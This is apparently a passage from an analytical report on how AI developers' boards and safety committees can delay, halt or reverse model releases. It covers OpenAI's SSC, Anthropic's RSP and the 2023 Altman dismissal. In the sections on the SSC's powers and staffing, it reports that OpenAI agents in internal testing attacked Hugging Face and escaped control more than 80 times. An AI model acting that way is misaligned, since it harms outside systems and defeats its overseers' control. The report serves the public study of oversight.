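| Outside checks of evaluations | Board can request an audit | OpenAI arranges them if it thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |

The new version leaves the directors' power unchanged, but it no longer promises the monthly reports where it sets out who decides. The directors can still demand any report, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and OpenAI's directors have not always known. In its change log, OpenAI describes the revision as clarifying the governance process and doesn't mention the monthly reports. The company may still send them, and the SSC, which it announced in May 2024 to oversee major releases (OpenAI, 2025), may get its information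 in other ways.

It has also become less clear which board the clause refers to. OpenAI wrote the text in April 2025, before its nonprofit went through that year's restructuring. The Foundation and the for-profit company now each have a board. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document describes the SSC as a committee of the Foundation's board and refers readers to the 2025 appendix that contains the reversal clause.

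"The Board" in the clause presumably means the Foundation's board, although section 141(a) gives the for-profit company's own directors the power to manage it. If the two boards disagreed about a release, the clause wouldn't settle which one prevails. For EU purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversees systemic risk.

On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the old version in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, to classify Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the framework's two danger levels.

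The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI did set out stronger safeguards for Astra, but it judged Astra, its most dangerous model so far, under rules it had already decided to rewrite. A board's second opinion would be especially useful in such a case.

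OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the evidence it should require before continuing a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes new reviews before a model moves to wider use. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and the SSC may oversee them. When the replacement is published, it will be worth checking whether it keeps the reversal clause and restores the automatic reports to directors.

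### Anthropic's approach

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no equivalent clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans for developing or deploying models can go ahead. They then promptly send the board and the LTBT their decision, the full Risk Report behind it and staff feedback on the report. That feedback should help directors notice weaknesses that management's account might leave out.

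A model can be on sale for months before directors receive a report that covers it, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, however, it publishes a separate analysis. If Anthropic started using a powerful model internally between two reports, the next report must also discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. The company's own staff write this after-the-fact review.

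The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases.

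This seems like a good place for a veto, because executives in a race will easily believe the argument that "our competitors will do it anyway." The weak point is that someone must decide whether that argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so the executives whose decision is in question may also decide whether they need approval.

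Anthropic's directors can reverse a release under their general power in section 141(a), even without a clause in the policy. They also approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, and receive quarterly updates on reported violations. If an investigation confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify them promptly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

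OpenAI has stated in writing that its board can reverse an executive decision, but it promises directors less information than it used to. Anthropic commits to telling its directors more, though it hasn't put the power to reverse decisions in writing. Anthropic's choice is probably more useful, because a Delaware board can reverse a decision anyway but can't easily make up for information it never receives.

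### How twelve frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. The study, done at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The possible scores were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider." One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

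Scores were low, ranging from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call it aspirational. Three of them, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, also helped write the risk management framework they based it on.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. OpenAI received its score because of the SSC and the reversal clause. Naver's framework goes further, since its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions itself. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI,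 scored 10% or less.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI said little about their boards in the 2025 versions of their frameworks that the study covered. Google DeepMind mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta referred to a leadership team. Microsoft gave named senior executives responsibility for risk and placed its framework under its general governance procedures, including internal audit. xAI scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

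The study measured what each company had written in a single document, so a score a tenth of OpenAI's doesn't mean a board has a tenth of the power. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. A board's legal power to overrule its executives comes from corporate law and the company's charter, which the study didn't assess. The low scores are still informative. If a framework never mentions the board, staff have no published rule on which decisions must go to the directors, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone above the chief executive has looked at a release.

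Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's was for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten. Its board now has a safety and risk committee, but the rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own, as Stelling and colleagues note, so its overall score could rise or fall. OpenAI's 90% was for the text that the company is now replacing.

### Has a full board ever used the power?

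Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy describes a real case in which the full board reversed an executive's decision. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework includes two invented examples. In one, a newly trained model turns out to be dangerously persuasive, and in the other, staff forecast that a future model will reach critical cyber capabilities. In both, the leadership accepts its advisers' recommendations and the board doesn't overrule the decision.

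The closest real examples of a board reversing an executive decision are OpenAI's pauses. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It wrote that "we" took these steps, without naming the person or body that decided. Under the framework's default rule, the chief executive would have decided, in which case the pauses show that management was cautious but aren't evidence about the board. The board certainly made the decision to dismiss Altman in 2023, but that didn't cancel a release.

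Outsiders could also miss a reversal, since board minutes are normally private. On this evidence, the full boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have solid legal power to reverse a particular decision, but neither has publicly tested it.

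## Safety committees that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more of a public record than the full boards. Its chair testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that executives did not push back. Both requests came before release. The published rules don't settle whether the committee can also withdraw a model that customers already use, stop employees from using one, or end a training run.

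### From advisers to overseers

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, the committee could make recommendations to the full board but could not stop a release. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. It also included five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee. Six of the ten members, including Altman, then worked for the company.

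The employees were useful for the review because they knew how OpenAI tested its models. But the committee could hardly check Altman's decisions while he was a member. He could hear every objection before the full board did, and five of the people who might object reported to him, directly or indirectly.

On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that Altman left. None of the listed members was an employee.

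OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board," which left it unclear whether it could delay a model if the other directors disagreed. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and it would receive reports on how models behaved after release. Those reports give members a chance to reconsider a launch, provided they have the power to act.

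The exact powers are in a written consent that the board adopted on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement. OpenAI has not published the consent.

### Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California memorandum

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Four paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the Safety and Security Committee's position in the new structure.

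Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security issues, Paragraph 8 requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company's charter contains this rule, which covers the directors' response to the SSC's decisions. If the committee wants a delay that would cost $500 million in sales, the directors can't lawfully oppose it on financial grounds.

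Directors could still argue that a delay would hurt the mission, for example by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. A mission this broad can justify many decisions, and outsiders can't see a director's actual reasons. The rule probably helps most when directors already want to delay a model and need legal protection against angry investors.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises two further doubts. First, the rule doesn't clearly extend to other areas where commercial interests and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Second, the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt the SSC to favor speed. On a strict reading, paragraph 8 excludes that gain from consideration because the nonprofit is a shareholder, but the SSC's members will still know about it.

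Under paragraph 9, the SSC stays in the nonprofit and is to have "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. A committee of one corporation's board can't normally give orders to another corporation, so the nonprofit and the PBC have to create this right by contract. If the PBC released a model without the SSC's approval, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract, though the two corporations have nearly the same directors.

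The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Outsiders don't know what that practice was, since neither the contract nor the 2024 consent is public. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendment. In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording and to say whether the SSC had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't tell from the published terms whether a military contract counts as a safety and security action.

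Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. Kolter therefore has no duties as a PBC director that could conflict with his committee work. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security.

This is a strong right to information, but it depends on what the PBC's directors know. If executives leave a decision out of the board papers, as former directors say Altman did, paragraph 10 gives Kolter no extra information.

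The SSC's best-known power is in paragraph 11, which lets it order "mitigation measures" "up to and including" halting a model's release, whether or not OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Those thresholds come from the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before release once a model's capabilities reach a level called "High." Suppose a new model falls just short of High on every test, but the committee's members suspect that the tests missed something. The committee can stop the release even if executives object that the model passed, and it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

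The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum notice period for this, although it requires at least 21 days for some other changes, such as a change of control over the PBC. It also doesn't require notice when the nonprofit's board replaces ordinary SSC members, so the board could weaken the SSC without changing its authority.

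Paragraphs 9 and 11 work differently when the committee does nothing. An SSC that can't agree, or hasn't had time to read the evidence, blocks a release if its approval is required but lets the release go ahead if it has to order a halt. Busy part-time directors are much more effective under the approval rule, so the choice of which actions the unpublished contract covers matters a great deal.

Delaware obtained matching terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only rule, the separate chair with the same access to meetings and papers, and the power to halt a release even when the risk thresholds would allow it. It describes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security. OpenAI's own framework, last updated six months before the restructuring, gives the committee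 a smaller role. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects safeguards, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions."

### Can the committee act after a launch?

The approval right in paragraph 9 is prior approval. A halt under paragraph 11 can correct a decision that executives have already made, but it still comes before the model reaches the public. Suppose instead that the SSC approves a model, and three weeks later a monitoring report shows that users can easily get around its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The published terms give the committee some basis for acting, but not a clear one:

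| Order the SSC might give | Basis in the published terms | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay or stop a planned release | Paragraph 11, explicitly | None |
| Withdraw a released model | "Mitigation measures"; oversight of "deployment" | Halting a release may be the strongest measure allowed |
| Stop internal use | "Mitigation measures" | Internal use may not count as a "release" |
| End a training run | Oversight of "model development" | Overseeing a process may not include ordering it to stop |

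The argument that the committee cannot withdraw a released model rests on the phrase "up to and including," which seems to make halting a release the committee's strongest power. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses have built into their software is more drastic than delaying its release, so anyone who wanted the committee to have that power had good reason to mention it.

The power to halt a release could also be read to cover models already in use, since people usually "halt" something that is already happening. OpenAI runs its main models on its own servers and gives customers access to them, so a release arguably continues for as long as that access stays open. The committee's 2024 mandate covers deployment as well as development, and the promised reports on released models would be of little use if members could not act on them.

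OpenAI's use of terms also supports a broad reading. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes monitoring a model after deployment to find out whether it needs additional safety measures, and response teams that act "to mitigate and contain incidents." Mitigation in this sense can come months after a launch. The SSC can therefore probably require the withdrawal of a hosted model, although a lawyer for the company could reasonably argue that it can't.

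The word "release" less clearly covers internal use. The committee's best argument is that safeguards are also mitigations, and that OpenAI already requires some of them for unreleased models. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with High cyber capabilities needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. If the SSC can require those safeguards, it can presumably tell the company to stop using or training the model until they are in place. The distinction between release and internal use matters in practice because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing.

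The approval right may also help here, but only when the company takes a new action that it could have to submit for approval, such as restarting an evaluation after a pause. Letting an evaluation continue is not obviously an action, so a committee with only an approval right might be able to block a restart but not stop the same test while it was running.

If the SSC lacks one of these powers, the PBC's own board could still give the order, and paragraph 8 would require it to consider only the mission. This is a decent fallback, but it would take longer and would return the decision to a board that includes Altman, whom OpenAI had taken off the committee. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the contract and the 2024 consent. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

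### Two formal requests

Kolter testified about the committee's record in *Musk v. Altman*, according to a transcript dated May 12, 2026. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." Many other times, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

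Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that any oversight body at a large AI developer has changed a decision about a release. It shows that executives have at least sometimes accepted a delay they didn't choose. But Kolter spoke of requests, and the quoted testimony doesn't include the models' names, the reasons for the delays or their length. His description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for new safeguards. Kolter also has an interest in presenting his own committee as effective, though inventing delays under oath would have been a serious risk.

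The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Executives may accept that the committee has the final word. They may also have seen little harm in these particular delays, in which case nobody knows what would happen if the SSC blocked a flagship model the week a competitor launched one. The committee may also have avoided requests that it expected the company to resist.

The informal delays may be more revealing than the two formal ones. When a release has to wait for the committee's final review, a member can delay it just by asking a good question, without the committee having to vote or accuse anyone. The company then wants to answer quickly and fully, because it can't release the product until it does.

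After a launch, this incentive reverses, because the model stays on sale while the committee waits for its data and executives lose nothing by answering slowly. To get the same leverage, the SSC would have to suspend the model before it had the data, which is a much bigger step than delaying a release. Kolter's testimony is therefore good evidence that the SSC can delay a release, but weak evidence that it could reverse one. Its power to withdraw a model, if it has one, remains untested.

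### Part-time members without known staff

The most serious criticism of the SSC is that its members may not have enough help to use their powers well. They are part-time directors, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive of its own.

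The workload has grown in the meantime. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026 over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a director spent just two hours on each case, that would take four full working weeks, before reading anything about the next model. (OpenAI's response, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, was that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it has made extensive efforts to address it.)

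Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum on the restructuring requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees, research and access to models that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could ask for a team of engineers to repeat the company's safety tests, and the PBC would have no good legal ground for refusing if the nonprofit's board backed the request. It isn't publicly known whether the SSC has ever made such a request.

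A borrowed engineer who spends six months finding fault with a model may later need a promotion from the managers who built it. The nonprofit could avoid this conflict of interest by hiring its own staff. It could afford to, since in March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the staffing criticism directly, but testimony by Taylor, who chairs both boards, comes closest. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and described it as a "grantmaking organization." He said the PBC does OpenAI's AI research and "ensures safety." Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC.

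Taylor is right that a committee can supervise research without running a laboratory. OpenAI also promised in 2024 that the SSC would regularly meet representatives of the company's safety and security teams. But the committee needs someone who can tell it when a test was badly designed or a reassuring result means little. If only the company's employees can do this, the SSC has formal authority over releases, but the people it oversees keep much of the real authority.

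The nonprofit has since added expertise to the committee itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, announced on September 9, 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board and advises the US government on technology, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He and Kolter give the committee at least two members who understand the technical evidence and have no seat on the PBC's board.

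Christiano also seems unlikely to approve releases out of politeness. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 15% over the next three years. Having another expert makes it easier for the SSC to recognize a bad safety report, but he can't replace a staff that reads every report. Christiano also asked the world to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can't yet verify the SSC's two formal delays because OpenAI hasn't published the details.

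### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Much less is public about the equivalent committee at Anthropic. A Reuters report on the company's 2026 prospectus, carried by KSL, names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee starts with the independence that OpenAI's lacked in its first months. Narasimhan's experience seems useful for this work because drug companies routinely monitor products after launch and sometimes withdraw them.

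The report names the committee and its members but doesn't describe its remit or mention any power to block a release. Anthropic's safety policy suggests the committee is advisory, because the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model can go ahead. The committee may review their decisions, question them and take its concerns to the full board. Until Anthropic discloses more, there is no good basis for counting the committee as a body that can stop a release.

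Giving a safety committee the power to stop a release would be easier at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's committee belongs to the board of the company that builds the models, so the directors could delegate their authority to it by resolution, without a contract between two corporations. They could also let it withdraw released models and stop internal use or training runs, because the full board can already do all of these.

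The wording of the resolution would matter even more if the committee had only two members. Under Delaware's default rules, both would have to attend and agree before the committee could act. One hesitant member could therefore block a release if it needed the committee's approval, or let it go ahead if the committee had to order a halt.

Anthropic's directors also work under a different legal standard, the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes from the revised prospectus. If withdrawing a model would cost $1 billion in revenue, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore shareholders' losses, while Anthropic's would have to consider them but could still decide that safety mattered more. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its purpose, even at a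 cost to near-term shareholder value.

OpenAI's written rule is stricter, but the difference may be small in practice because courts rarely question how disinterested directors strike such a balance. It matters more whether Anthropic's committee can order a withdrawal at all, which outsiders could learn from its charter if the company published it.

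## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

Dismissal is the strongest sanction a board has against a chief executive, and the formal procedure is simple. Delaware law leaves the selection and terms of officers to a company's bylaws or its board. Bylaws usually let the directors remove any officer at any time by an ordinary majority vote.

The directors don't need cause to dismiss a chief executive. Cause means misconduct or another serious fault defined in the executive's contract, and it mostly affects the money the executive receives on leaving. A chief executive dismissed without cause may be entitled to severance pay and to shares that would otherwise lapse, but normally can't get the job back by proving that they did nothing wrong.

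OpenAI's board had more power than most in 2023. It governed a nonprofit with no shareholders, and it could remove its own members. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can't remove one another, so a dismissed chief executive who is also a director keeps the board seat.

Dismissing a chief executive leaves their past decisions in force, and the successor may also support them. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they did not announce that they were withdrawing a model or ending a deal. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said three weeks later that the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to pursue its mission, according to Fortune (2023).

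### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. Sutskever and the three outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner) voted to dismiss Altman. A majority of the full board required four votes, so the outside directors could not have dismissed him without Sutskever.

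On Friday, November 17, Altman was in Las Vegas, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

The board's public statement, OpenAI (2023), named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported that the directors said that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

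On Saturday, November 18, investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, and Fan and Nguyen cite reports that the board already wanted him and Brockman back. Altman had flown home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile," according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the magazine that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

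On **Sunday, November 19**, the directors replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gives a later count of more than 700 out of about 770. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever,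 who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chairman, Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman formally resumed his post on November 29 and that Sutskever, by then off the board, had said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

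Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on the board's decisions. The four remaining directors had the legal authority to keep Shear and refuse every demand. Instead, they used it to reinstate Altman and give up most of their own seats.

### The people who could leave

The most convincing explanation for Altman's reinstatement is that staff and investors could take much of OpenAI's value elsewhere. If a steel company's managers walk out, the owners still have the mill, but much of what OpenAI owned in 2023 was useful only with the people who knew how to build the next model. Those people could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and already had a license to its technology.

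A threat to resign is usually weak because the person making it would lose a salary, but Microsoft's job offer removed most of that cost. The offer also weakened the directors' case for holding out. They had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and according to the staff letter, they had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued under a board with no duty to that mission, so even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to settle.

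Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million in shares on paper had to choose between a large payment within months and a stake in a company that might soon have no researchers. Many of the signatories surely admired Altman as well, and it is impossible to tell from their signatures how much they acted from loyalty and how much from self-interest.

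Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back. She helped bring him back, so she has a reason to think so, but she was also better placed than almost anyone to judge the mood of the staff. Customers seem to have mattered less. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said its business customers did not drop their plans over the crisis.

It is unclear how many employees would have left. They risked little by signing once nearly all their colleagues had, and refusing may have felt risky. But the directors had no safe way to find out, because the damage might have been permanent even if they had rejected the employees' demands and only a third of the researchers had left.

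### A one-sentence explanation

The board also made the revolt easier by giving its reasons briefly and preparing little support. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the review found that the directors had rushed the dismissal, given important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Brockman said that Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance.

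The directors had more material than they published. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, citing The New Yorker's investigation, reports that in the autumn of 2023 Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman from internal messages and personnel documents. Mowshowitz adds that Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the memos as disappearing messages. The staff had only the board's one sentence about candor to weigh against years of working with a successful chief executive.

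The directors kept their plan secret before the announcement because, Toner later said, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. His weekend of phone calls suggests they were right. The benefit of staying silent after Friday is less clear. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect employees who had confided in them, but they could probably have described one or two incidents without naming a source.

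The board's choice of interim leaders best shows its lack of preparation. Murati had told the board about problems with Altman, and the directors apparently assumed from this that she would support his removal. Within two days she was working against it. In a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Toner said that Murati had been watching to see which side would prevail without realizing that she would decide the outcome. Shear had no ties to Altman's management team, yet the board hired him without first convincing him that it had a case for removing Altman.

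If Murati had read the memos beforehand and agreed to defend the decision, the staff would have heard the board's side from someone they knew. That might have given the board another week or two. It would not have rescued the share sale or stopped Microsoft from hiring, so better communication alone probably would not have made the dismissal last.

### Whether Altman deserved it

A third possibility is that the directors misjudged the case for removal and the staff corrected their mistake. The main evidence for this is the WilmerHale review. According to OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Summers, two of the new directors, chose the firm after interviewing several and oversaw the review. WilmerHale began work in December 2023, interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents.

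OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal." According to the firm, the directors had not dismissed him because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure or that it was developing them too fast, and they weren't worried about its finances or about what it had told investors, customers and business partners. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

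The phrase about removal is weaker than it sounds. Boards have discretion because very little that a chief executive does *obliges* a board to dismiss them. A finding that the directors could have kept Altman doesn't mean they were wrong to dismiss him.

The finding on safety is also easy to misread, because what WilmerHale called a breakdown of trust could still matter a great deal for safety. The board relied on Altman to know what to check, and Toner has said that he misinformed it about which GPT-4 features a safety panel had approved. A director could believe that those features were harmless and still lose confidence in him for giving the wrong answer.

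Outsiders can't test the review's conclusions because OpenAI never published a full report, and one may not exist. OODA Loop described the lawyers as submitting a report, but the reporter Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote The New Yorker's investigation, says that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he adds that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving, and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. That doesn't make them biased, but a finding that Altman should go would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end.

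Some of the later evidence supports the old board. Toner and McCauley testified in 2026 about decisions Altman had not told them about. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati was asked under oath whether she believed Altman had been truthful about the lawyers' clearance for skipping a safety review, and she answered "no." The New Yorker's reporters found that the case against him rested on a pattern of conduct rather than a single quarrel. In a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this.

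Murati also testified that the company had been at risk of falling apart without Altman. Her two statements are consistent, because a chief executive can mislead people and still be someone the company needs.

In an interview the day after the November 2026 midterm elections, Toner said she would "of course" make the same decision again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She added that "we" are in a bad position if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for different structures that involve more people (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026).

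The strength of the board's case for the dismissal probably had little to do with the outcome. Most of the employees who signed the letter had not seen the board's evidence, so their revolt is almost no indication of its quality. The directors most clearly misjudged the reaction. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

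The people who wanted Altman gone did get something out of the settlement. He stayed off the board until March 2024, when the directors accepted WilmerHale's findings and gave him back his seat. At the same time, the directors added three outside members to the board, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. Of the five kinds of correction, the sanction mostly failed, but some rules for future decisions changed. New rules alone may not reassure those who wanted him removed, because a former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman had a habit of building structures that constrained him "on paper" and later getting around them.

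### Nvidia, and what carries over to other boards

*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) describes a similar reversal by the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. According to the article, Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and the board refused his first offer to return. It reportedly reinstated him by a unanimous vote on November 23, after talks with him and "input" from senior government officials.

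President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, and Vice President Vance made the case to the directors. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterward, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press story. Trump likes to take credit, so the directors may have had their own reasons. An obvious one was Nvidia's share price, which had fallen sharply and rose more than 31% on the day Huang returned.

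Huang resigned rather than being dismissed, but in both cases the directors had a clear legal right not to reinstate the former chief executive, and people without a vote persuaded them to change their minds. At OpenAI the pressure came mainly from employees and a large investor. At Nvidia it came from the White House and the stock market, though staff and investors also signed a petition. A listed company's share price can show within minutes how investors judge a board's decision, which could make it harder for Anthropic's directors to stand by a decision now than before the company went public.

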